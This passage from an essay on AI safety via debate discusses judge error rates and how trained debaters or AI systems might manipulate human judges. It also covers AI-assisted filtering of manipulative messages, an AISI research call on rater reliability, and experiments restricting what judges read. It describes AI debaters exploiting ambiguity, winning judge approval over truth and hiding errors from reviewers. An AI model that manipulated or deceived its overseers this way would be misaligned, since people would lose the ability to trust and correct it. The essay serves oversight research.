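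Bob can't write down his decision for every possible question. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob at the start, as in cross-examination, and asking it whether to overrule each question that comes up. Testing the copy on random questions from μ would show whether it overrules too many. But the copy would have to think out a great deal in advance.

In 2016, Christiano preferred not to measure security by the share of bad inputs, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Irving's rule partly addresses this by letting the errors fall wherever they do most damage. But the share still depends on μ. If μ consists of questions people normally meet, ε may well be small, but trained debaters may ask very different questions, and people could be wrong about most of them. If μ consists of the questions trained debaters actually ask, researchers can observe it, but they have less reason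 to assume that people answer them well. In 2018, Wei Dai had raised the same worry about unfamiliar questions.

Wei Dai replied to Irving's post by asking how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers to many of the questions. He also suspected that Alice might lose even when she was right. Suppose μ covers a million questions and ε is one in 1,000, so that Bob can overrule 1,000 answers. If Alice's case for a new tram line depends on 200 judgements, Bob can overrule all of them.

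Irving answered only the first objection. Sometimes a larger team of experts with more time can give better answers, and researchers can compare the judges' answers with those. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the AI stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. He admitted this wasn't ideal. It would set ε according to how much caution developers could accept, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

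Another commenter argued that a single error rate is too simple, because tired judges make fairly random mistakes, while someone who manipulates a judge can push every mistake in the same direction. This is close to the old distinction between reliability and security, though the commenter didn't use those terms.

Training may also make errors harder to find even if nobody intends to manipulate anyone. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues this about AI agents that do alignment research. Much of this research has no clear standard of success, and people judge it in systematically flawed ways. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain are mostly the ones they are least likely to catch. Reviewers who judged ordinary research well may therefore do much worse on the work of an AI trained to satisfy them.

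### How reliable should a judge be?

Researchers need experiments with people to find out which errors matter. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a call for research proposals, describes raters who know less than the model they are judging and make systematic errors because of limited attention, faulty reasoning or moral blind spots. It sets no limit on the size of these errors, but it assumes that someone could in principle establish how good a model's output is, even if the raters can't.

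The call is part of the Alignment Project, which *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025) describes as a fund of over £15 million. Among other things, the institute wants to know whether it helps to give more weight to confident raters, combine several people's ratings or let raters discuss a case first. Some proposed experiments concern AI assistants, which raters may ignore or trust too much. Others would test cross-examination and prover-estimator debate with human participants, and measure how much small changes in wording or probability affect the outcome.

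Barnes argued in 2025 that experiments should test whether well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question reach the right answer with very high reliability. Many experiments instead test only whether a method beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. That takes many judgements, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

Sample-size calculations support her. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 70 to 75 per cent accuracy, researchers need about 1,250 judgements in each group, and the improved judges are still wrong a quarter of the time. But if judges get all of 59 randomly chosen debates right, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate on such debates is below 5 per cent, and 59 debates are few enough to spend days on each.

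The result would apply only to debates like those in the sample, so the dishonest debaters would need to be as skilful as the AI that people eventually want to judge and have time to practise against the judges. Otherwise the experiment would measure how judges cope with ordinary mistakes and weak opponents.

### An AI that reads the message first

An AI could warn people about manipulation, as an alternative to training them to resist it. In an online discussion with Wei Dai, Christiano imagined a future in which automated systems read most messages before he does. The systems tell him what effect a message is meant to have, so that he can decide how to respond or whether to read it. If the message would lead him to a false belief, they explain the mistake. If it contains a threat, they help him follow his chosen policy for dealing with threats.

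Wei Dai asked how this would work against a patient attacker. Suppose he told his own AI to talk to Christiano in his name, perhaps for years, until Christiano adopted some ideology. Each message might look like part of a normal conversation about ethics.

Christiano thought recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. If the attacker generates many messages and picks the one it predicts will be most effective, an equally capable defender can make the same prediction. One such message might occur by chance, but after several the defender would notice that they all push in the same direction.

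This works best when the defender can tell that the direction is wrong. In philosophy, neither a person nor their AI may be able to tell whether a good argument or manipulation changed the person's mind. Wei Dai also worried about a filter that predicts what an uncorrupted person would say and treats anything else as suspicious. People might avoid saying anything the filter wouldn't predict, so which ideas could spread would come to depend on its predictions. Christiano answered that people could postpone the hardest moral questions until after the period of rapid technological change, and meanwhile tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good.

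Someone overseeing an AI's training needs a defender about as capable as that AI, and a reason to trust that defender. Debate is meant to make the opposing debater that defender, but the opponent also learns to win the judge's approval, so the judge can't simply trust its warnings.

### Showing the judge less

Little of this work takes up Christiano's idea of protecting judges by restricting what they see. Neither the safety case sketch nor Irving's proposal would limit judges to a set of inputs small enough to test, such as the hundred million questions of 2018. Most of the institute's proposed experiments would give raters more time, discussion or help. The call mentions software that removes or rewords parts of what a human auditor reads, but this is meant to protect confidential information.

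Some proposals are partial exceptions. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are probably biased. This would keep those questions from the judge without making the others shorter. In the debates they describe, the judge also sees only the last small claim, mainly to save time. They warn that a debater could then exploit an ambiguous word, as in the iceberg debate, without the judge noticing. Recchia and colleagues would ideally hide which answer the untrusted model prefers, so that judges can't simply defer to it, but they doubt this will always be possible.

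The persuasion experiments come closest to testing shorter inputs. To find out why the AI was winning, Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at about the length and speed of the debaters, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Because length and speed changed together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

Even so, the restricted AI kept about 70 per cent of its effect with less than a fifth as many words per message. Participants still read roughly 350 words from it in a typical conversation. Saunders estimated that 38 words allow 10³⁰ possible inputs, a number at which Christiano no longer felt safe. The experiment therefore doesn't show how easily an AI could influence a judge who reads only ten words.
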